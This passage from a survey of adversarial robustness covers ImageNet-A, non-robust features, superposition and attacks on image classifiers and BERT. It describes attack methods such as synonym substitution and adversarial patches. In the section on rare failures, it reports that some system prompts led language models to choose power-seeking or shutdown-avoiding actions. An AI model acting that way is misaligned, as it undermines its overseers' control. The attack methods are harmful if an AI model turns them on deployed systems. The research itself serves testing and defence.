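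ImageNet-A is also not a representative sample, because of how its images were selected. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs. The two networks failed on 8,925 of these. Removing repeated confusions left 1,452, from which the researchers chose the final 80 by hand. A model that got those 80 wrong and every other dragonfly right would score 0% on this part of ImageNet-A and 99.9% on the original download. Hendrycks and colleagues could have picked hundreds more with more time, so the true share of clear but misclassified dragonflies is higher than 80 in 81,413, but we can't calculate it from the dataset.

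ImageNet-A also can't be used to find which mistakes are most common, because it includes at most 15 images of each confusion. Comparisons between models are slightly skewed as well. The filter removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, so a network that resembles ResNet-50 will probably look worse than an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes. ImageNet-A is good evidence that several models share a kind of failure on unaltered photographs, but estimating how often a model will fail in use requires a random sample of the inputs it will get there.

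### A wider meaning of "robustness"

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a discussion of a paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that help predict the right label. In their comment, Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the argument as a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models rely on superficial regularities in their training data and fail when those regularities change. An adversarial perturbation is the worst possible change of this kind.

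In one experiment, a filter removed everything but the finest detail from the images used to train the networks. To a person these images look plain grey, but the networks still classified half of the ImageNet test images correctly. A network that can use such detail will make more mistakes when a blurred lens or a compressed file removes it, even without an attacker.

Gilmer and Hendrycks also thought that research on small perturbations could do harm, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail but more sensitive to broad changes such as fog. For example, Ford and colleagues had found that an ordinary network classified 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the most severe contrast corruption, while an adversarially trained one classified only 55.3% correctly. Gilmer and Hendrycks concluded that robustness to Lp perturbations was mostly unrelated to both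 security and real-world robustness, and they asked for harder and more varied test sets.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They fully agreed that Lp perturbations are a very small part of what a model should withstand, and that a wider notion of robustness would become more important. But they were studying whether models use the same features as people, and a pattern that people can't see is the right thing to study for that purpose. They added that sensitivity to noise might come from useful features, although most researchers had regarded it as a defect that better models would lose.

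The two sides agreed about what a deployed model needs but differed on what they were trying to find out. The corruption tests only partly support the comment's complaint about adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved the overall score, with large gains on noise and blur, and made performance much worse only on fog and contrast. Whether that trade is worthwhile in practice depends on how often the model will encounter these conditions, which ImageNet-C-style tests don't measure. Rohan Taori and colleagues later examined whether resistance to artificial corruptions carries over to natural shifts.

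### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argued that ordinary errors and adversarial examples largely have the same cause. Image classifiers make mistakes when random noise is added to an image, and the researchers used simple geometry to argue that these mistakes imply an adversarial example close to the original image. If they are right about the shared cause, we could learn about both kinds of error by testing on images with ordinary damage.

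Take an image that a linear classifier gets right, and make many copies with random noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel value. A linear classifier has a flat boundary between its two answers, so the only part of the noise that matters is the part that points straight at the boundary. That part is a single random number, normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gets a share μ of the copies wrong, where μ is below one half, the L2 distance d from the original image to the nearest error is:

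d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations from its mean in a given direction 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

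The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, but Ford and colleagues found that, for several neural networks, most images had an error at roughly the predicted distance. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph for a miniature poodle when σ was 0.08. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack targeting any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of mistake can be a poor predictor of the distance to the nearest mistake of any kind.

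They also used a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. It gives the same expression, −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), as an upper limit on the median distance to an error, but that distance is from the noisy copies, not the clean original. A non-linear network could therefore, in principle, make errors in noise and still have none close to the original image.

The handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained is an exception, since it resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* cites a proof that the reverse is also possible, with networks robust to random noise but vulnerable to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise hardly protected their network from attack, though Ford and colleagues got moderate protection from it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The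 connection seems to hold for typical photograph classifiers, but it doesn't hold for every network.

Measuring accuracy on images with Gaussian noise is an easy way to check a new defence, because it requires no search for attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved this accuracy. They advised scepticism about any defence said to resist small perturbations that does not also improve accuracy under distribution shift.

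### Errors that random testing would never find

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the same question on artificial data, where the right answer is always known. Each data point lay on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which.

After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues put its error rate below one in 10 million, which is likely but not certain, because a network with exactly that rate would make no errors on 20 million points about 14% of the time. They then started from random points and searched for errors by moving along the sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

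They also trained a simpler network whose errors they could calculate from its parameters. Versions of it with estimated error rates of 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²⁰, far below one in 100 million, still had adversarial examples.

"Adversarial Spheres" proves that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can't be much more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on that sphere and n is the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit.

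The errors in this experiment are natural inputs in one sense, because every point on the sphere is equally likely. But at an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and a billion random inputs a day, we would expect to wait more than 250 million years to find one by chance. A gradient-based search can find one in at most 1,000 steps. We can therefore ignore such errors if we care only about accidents, but not if we expect attackers.

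Real images may not behave like spheres. Even on the artificial data, the search found no errors when there were fewer than 100 dimensions. For handwritten digits, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An actual network with 0.7% error had mistakes at a distance of 1.3. Its errors were much closer to the images than its error rate required, so its robustness to small perturbations could be improved without first improving its ordinary accuracy.

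### Failures that appear only in deployment

Failures that are rare in testing but common in deployment are harder to dismiss. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. One billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

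To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once, the developer would need to test about 3 million random queries. A clean result on 1,000 queries is weak evidence, because at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million failures a day.

Jones and colleagues tried to learn more from a small test. A language model's answers vary, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each test query, which they called its elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

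Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to follow a power law in the number of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in their test and extended it.

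In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, but a plain test would have reported no failures.

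Those queries came from simulated misusers, but a second experiment tested something closer to accidental harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then used multiple-choice questions to see which prompts led the model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of how often this would happen were typically wrong by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test results instead of only the highest, was typically wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

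The forecasts assume that test queries come from the same source as deployment queries, an assumption that fails under distribution shift. A larger sample of hospital photographs, for example, would still not represent photographs taken with phones. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, but noted that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries, still far short of the billions that a popular model receives.

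Jones and colleagues also discussed searching for failures by optimisation, as an attacker would, instead of sampling inputs. A search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and it can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs or stops too early. Sampling can miss rare failures or draw on the wrong population. Jones and colleagues recommended weighing the assumptions behind the two methods against each other when deciding whether to deploy a model.

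## The case that unnatural inputs reveal what a model has learned

Random samples and forecasts help a developer estimate how often a model will fail. A third group of researchers wants to know what the model has learned. They test general claims, such as "this model recognises cats as people do". That claim covers every picture in which people would see a cat, including pictures nobody has taken, so one clear exception refutes it, however rare such pictures are.

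The general claim is that the model gives the answer people would give for every input in some set. The failure rate is the probability that it gives a different answer when inputs are drawn according to how common they are in use. The general claim doesn't depend on how common an input is, so one counterexample refutes it, even an extremely rare one. Because a counterexample can be that rare, finding one is almost no evidence about the failure rate. After an attack finds one cat image that the model misreads, the model might still misread one ordinary cat image in ten or one in a billion.

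Sometimes we can't tell from ordinary data what a model has learned, however much we have. Suppose that in a large collection of photographs, every photograph of a boat shows water and no other photograph does. A model that detects boats and a model that detects water will give the same answers on all of them, and both will score 100%. Telling the models apart takes a picture unlike those in the collection, such as one of a boat on a lawn. The picture could be a crude montage of a scene that will never occur, as long as people agree that it shows a boat.

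Image classifiers and people both make mistakes, so an error counts against the claim that a model recognises cats as people do only if the image has a clear right answer and people wouldn't make the same mistake. If people and the model both take a blurred cat for a fox, the model is still recognising cats as people do. A defender of the model could narrow the claim to photographs like those in the test set. The narrower claim may well be true, but it gives us no reason to expect right answers on anything else.

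We would also learn little about how a model generally works from a single freak input. We learn more from adversarial perturbations because, as Goodfellow pointed out, a single method can fool an undefended model on nearly every image.

### Reasons for attacking a model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists security as one of three common reasons for testing models against adversarial examples, but concedes that real adversaries may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs.

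Another reason was to find out how badly a system can behave when its surroundings vary unpredictably. A million random tests would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Carlini and colleagues added that if a powerful adversary can't cause the system to misbehave, we have strong evidence that random variation won't either. This holds only for the kinds of variation the adversary was allowed to use, since a network can resist small adversarial perturbations and still handle random noise no better than a network without that resistance.

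Carlini and colleagues' remaining reason was to measure progress towards human abilities, which is the closest of their reasons to the counterexample argument. On some tasks where models are more accurate than people, small perturbations can reduce the models' accuracy to random guessing, far below that of the least informed person. They took this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy.

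They also wanted every defence to come with a threat model, even when the researcher has no interest in security. Without a stated limit on the changes allowed, a claim that a model is robust is either impossible to test or trivially false, since anyone can "fool" a cat classifier by replacing the cat with a dog. Gilmer and colleagues had objected that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small, but small changes are still useful for testing what a model has learned because they are meant to leave the right answer unchanged.

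### Training a new model on the perturbations

A counterexample shows that the model differs from people, but not what the model relies on. The model may be reacting to a quirk of its parameters, or it may have found a real pattern in the data that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that such patterns account for at least some adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

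"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker changes each input in the most harmful way allowed.

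Suppose, with invented numbers, that y × f(x) averages 0.8 for one feature, and an attacker can lower that average to 0.7 at worst. The feature is both useful and robust. For another feature, the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 1, to −0.7, so under attack the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features, because both improve its accuracy on unaltered data.

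To test whether non-robust features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on correctly labelled images in the usual way. They then chose a new class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier assigned it to the new class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting images looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

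In one version, each new class was random. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so every dog might become a cat and every cat a bird. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training data for the new model | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
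| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the original | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the new classes were random, a picture's visible content was unrelated to its label, so the new model must have learned mainly from the perturbations. What it learned helped it to recognise cats in unperturbed pictures. The simplest explanation is that the perturbation added something that ordinary pictures of cats also contain.

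The fixed version is a harder test because the visible content predicts the training label, which is wrong. A model that learned only from what people can see would call every real dog a cat and score close to 0%. The new model could have learned this rule, but it classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the non-robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network, so that only features this network used would still predict the label. Ordinary training on the new images gave a model with good accuracy and substantial resistance to attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the resulting model had almost no resistance.

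If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks should pick up the same ones, which would explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that different hastily written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, so transfer is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only a kind of programming error. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

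Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this account, a model that recognises cats differently from people has still learned something true about pictures of cats.

### Perturbations that carry nothing useful

Several researchers offered other explanations in the *Distill* discussion. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a hint of the new class's shape or colour. Goh estimated that these traces explained at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random classes. They are less likely to explain the result in the fixed version, where a faint trace of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

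Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on the original test set. Wallace saw the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. The wrong labels depend on a classifier that had learned from correct ones, so some of its knowledge can pass to the new model. This explains how the new model could gain that knowledge, but the knowledge could still include non-robust features.

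The most direct challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), whose *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* introduced an attack designed to exploit only the peculiarities of one network. A standard attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane might make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and blue is a useful clue for other networks too. To avoid such shared clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. At each step, the attack pushed the target network towards "plane" and the other ten towards "dog".

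Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, giving each picture the label of the next class in a fixed order. These results are for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Measure | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New model's accuracy with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
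| New model's accuracy with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack worked almost as well on its target model but hardly transferred to others. A model trained on the images it produced learned almost nothing about the correct classes. It learned from the visible content instead, so it gave dogs the label of the next class and scored well below chance on the ordinary test.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. With white as +1 and black as −1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through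 the data gave a robust network. Nakkiran argued that the network first learned the right boundary and then distorted it to fit the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they accept Nakkiran's point in a footnote to their paper. They added that the new perturbations supported their account of transfer, because a new model learned nothing from the attack that didn't transfer. That seems right, so one practical check is whether a perturbation also fools other networks. If it fools only the network it was built for, it is poor evidence of any pattern in the data, although it still refutes a general claim about that network.

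### Features that share the same directions

Both sides in 2019 focused mainly on where the patterns come from. More recent work looks at how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 500 numbers can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

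If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the reading for feature j is:

reading for j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is interference from other features. Suppose that "cat" overlaps with 100 other features by 0.05 each, and the network ignores any reading below 0.3. An ordinary picture without a cat might contain three of those features at strength 1, which adds 0.15 to the reading for "cat", too little to register. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.1 adds 0.5 (100 × 0.05 × 0.1), and the network detects a cat. Many small changes add up to a large one, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, but here the overlaps determine which changes matter. Ordinary pictures almost never activate the features in this combination.

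In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When features appeared less often, the networks packed more of them into the same space. Vulnerability generally rose with packing, except for a dip where the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones.

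The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's internal values from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for versions of ResNet-18 that were more resistant to attack, as we would expect if those versions had less superposition. Adversarial training may change other things that make reconstruction easier, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of any. They also found that attacking the network with projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in its last stage from 126 to 351, while the weaker fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

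Gorton and Lewis suggested that superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment if the perturbations consist of overlapping combinations of useful features, but they did not test this directly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which each class has its own group of numbers and the right answer is the class with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after any perturbation, which is impossible with photographs. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. With fewer dimensions, adversarial examples appeared, and the perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical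 directions and about 0 means unrelated ones).

Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the groups of numbers varied independently, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a common pattern determined which classes tended to be active together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Nakkiran's result fits this account if separately trained networks share some overlaps but not others, though the study did not examine that case.

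Stevinson and colleagues found similar effects in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. For CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, they made the network compress its information into a few dimensions just before the final answer. They then used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Since the correlations come from successful attacks, the attacks on the ten-dimensional network must have worked largely for reasons other than these overlaps. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and that its importance probably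 varies between models.

If superposition is the cause, a network could represent cats correctly yet detect one where there is none, because unrelated features interfere with that representation. The error would still refute the claim that the network recognises cats the way people do, but it would not show that the network had learned to represent cats incorrectly.

### Signal, noise or artefact

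According to an argument from the philosophy of science, some non-robust features may be artefacts, which fall between real patterns and mere noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Another example is the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know the cause may conclude that the horn itself has changed, but one who does can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

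An artefact can therefore be a good predictor and still mislead. In the relabelling experiment, accuracy on ordinary test images shows that a pattern is predictive, but not where it comes from. The pattern might belong to the objects in the pictures or arise from the way networks process images.

A pattern can matter even if people can't see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, and they can see contrasts in a bird's plumage that we can't. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might misunderstand the bird's mating display.

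Whether a pattern counts as an error can also depend on what we use it for. When an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help someone timing the beats but seriously mislead someone using the voltage to set a pacemaker.

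On this argument, we can't classify non-robust features in general as knowledge or error until we know how each kind arises. We could start by checking whether networks with different designs and training settings learn the same pattern. Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer even between networks of one design. A pattern that many networks share is more likely to be in the data, but it could still be an artefact of something the networks have in common.

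### From a synthetic patch to a traffic light

Even a pattern we know is real may tell us little if we can't describe it. Browne and Swift (2020) pointed out that adversarial examples are formally equivalent to counterfactual explanations, since both identify a change to the input that would change the output. A bank gives a counterfactual explanation when it tells a rejected applicant that an extra £5,000 of income would have secured the loan. This explains the decision because people know what income is, whereas a list of pixel changes means nothing to them.

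In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for attacks that people could describe. They optimised the internal values that an image generator network turns into a realistic picture, instead of optimising the pixels. The generator produced a patch covering one-sixteenth of a photograph, designed to make a ResNet-50 classifier give a chosen wrong answer. They optimised each patch over many photographs, positions and distortions so that it couldn't depend on the details of a single picture.

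One attack was meant to make the classifier mistake bees for flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel worked, but it was a fine texture with no recognisable objects. The patch from the generator contained coloured circles, which suggested that the classifier had wrongly learned to associate bees alongside colourful balls with the label "fly".

The circles might have been irrelevant, because a hidden pattern in the patch could have fooled the classifier instead. To check, Casper and colleagues looked for an ordinary object that also had circles and chose a traffic light. They took a photograph of one, which had not been optimised to fool the network, and pasted it into a photograph of a bee that the classifier had labelled correctly with 55% confidence. The classifier then labelled the picture a fly with 97% confidence.

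The test could have failed, so it is better evidence than a plausible description of the patch. Pasting in a picture of the target class usually wouldn't have worked. In a separate comparison across many classes, small photographs of the target class produced an average confidence of only 0.24% in that class.

The evidence is limited. Casper and colleagues allowed themselves ten natural images for an attack of this kind, so some successes could be luck. They showed the six of 50 source photographs in which confidence rose most, and described the evaluation as a proof of concept. The results show that the classifier can make this mistake, but not how strongly a traffic light affects a typical picture of a bee.

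The picture with the traffic light is also a montage, but the same hypothesis implies that the classifier should mistake bees for flies more often in unedited photographs when round, colourful objects are nearby. A researcher could test this by collecting photographs of bees near traffic lights, berries or beads and checking whether the classifier makes this mistake more often on them than on photographs of bees on their own.

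## Whether an altered input still has a right answer

An attack demonstrates an error only if the original answer is still right after the change. The montage of a bee and a traffic light shows a classifier error only because people still see a bee in it. This condition is different from realism. The montage is unlikely to appear in ordinary data, but its original label is still valid. A film review in which someone has replaced "riveting" with "baffling" reads like ordinary writing, but it may no longer be favourable. If a model then changes its answer from positive to negative, the attack would count as a success even though the model may well have classified the new text correctly.

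Some tasks have a right answer whatever people think. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of predicting whether a number is prime. The right answer is harder to establish for an altered photograph, because it no longer records a real scene and we have little except human judgement for deciding what it shows. The standard formula assumes that a small change leaves the original label right.

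### Small changes that alter the answer

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found that a small Lp distance between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. Some pairs look alike but are far apart under the norm, and others are close but look different.

The earlier example of a photograph shifted by one pixel shows that a change doesn't need a small norm to leave the right answer intact. Sharif and colleagues measured two small pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, that other researchers had shifted or rotated just enough to fool a network. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had changed by 87% or more of the full range.

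To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 images each, choosing from ten options. Some saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool a network, and the rest saw images altered by about the same amount to fool both a network and people. The percentages show how often people gave the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
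|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4% to 5% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to change as few pixels as possible. People who saw the edited digits almost never gave the original label, and they rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average. They were probably reading the new digit correctly.

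The results for digits are stronger evidence than those for colour pictures. The digit edits changed slightly fewer pixels than a published attack did. But for colour pictures, the L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and the L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 change that the usual budget allows. Sharif and colleagues accepted that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits. They also built the most misleading images on purpose, so the experiment shows what a budget permits, not what an ordinary attack typically produces. Still, their L∞ attack on networks lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, even though they had adjusted it to keep the pictures looking like the originals.

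Other measures of similarity have the same weakness. The structural similarity index (SSIM) is meant to match human judgement of how alike two images are, and identical images score 1. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, and the result scored 0.95 against the original. The original with random noise added scored only 0.87, though it still showed the same person, and the slightly moved horse scored 0.36.

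### The highest reachable score on the standard benchmark

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) also found invalid labels at the usual budget. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Under attack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the attacked versions of those images.

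The published totals imply that the three people got about 64% of them right on average, while GPT-4 got 44%. If the people would also have been right about every attacked image that the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had produced what looked like a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing clear. With all 727 removed, the model's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

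A model that gave the original label for every valid image and for no invalid one would score 92.73% on the full test. A model could score higher only by luck or by giving the original label, such as "horse", for an image in which people see a dog. A model that did as well as the three raters would score about 90%. The 2024 record was 26 percentage points below a perfect score but, on this evidence, only about 17 points below human performance.

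Bartoldson and colleagues also found a limit near 90%, but by fitting a curve to results from networks of many sizes trained on varying amounts of data. The curve levelled off there even for unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that limit with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but the human one is rough. It relies on three members of the research team and assumes they would have made no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. Some of their mistakes also had nothing to do with the attack. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the same images unaltered, which means they misread more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to make out.

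The limit may also vary from model to model, because each attack is built for a particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than those made by attacking an ordinary one. If so, invalid labels will become more of a problem as defences improve. But they don't explain most of the record model's errors, since 72% of the 2,629 images it got wrong still had a valid label.

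An image can look obviously altered and still have a valid label. A badly recoloured car, for example, is still a car. *SCOOTER*, the study of attacks without an Lp limit, tested three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". All six attacks were noticeable, so they failed at stealth, but the ratings don't show whether the labels were still valid.

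### Synonyms that change the meaning

Text has no equivalent of a faint pixel change, because a reader can see every altered word. Many attacks on text therefore try to keep the meaning the same, replacing words with synonyms until the model changes its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) checked how well two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved meaning.

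In one example, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new text negative. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below their standard of 4. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

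Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The attack scores how similar two words or two sentences are, and rejects any replacement that scores too low. They raised the minimum for words from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum for sentences to 0.98, values they had chosen by asking people which changes kept the meaning. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. They attacked BERT, a language model they had trained separately for each task.

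| Task | Success of the original attack | Success of the strict attack |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same question, with more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On the three review tasks, where people rated the results, the average score for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. In some of the attacks that still succeed, the model is plainly wrong. One reviewer advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" turned BERT's answer from negative to positive.

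The grammar check accounted for little of the fall in the attack's success rate. When Morris and colleagues dropped it but kept the other rules, the success rate on Yelp reviews rose only from 5.3% to 5.8%. When they instead dropped the rule that replacements must be similar words, it rose to 74.6%. Bad grammar makes a text less realistic, but readers can usually still tell whether a review is positive, whereas replacing a word with one that isn't a synonym can change the right answer.

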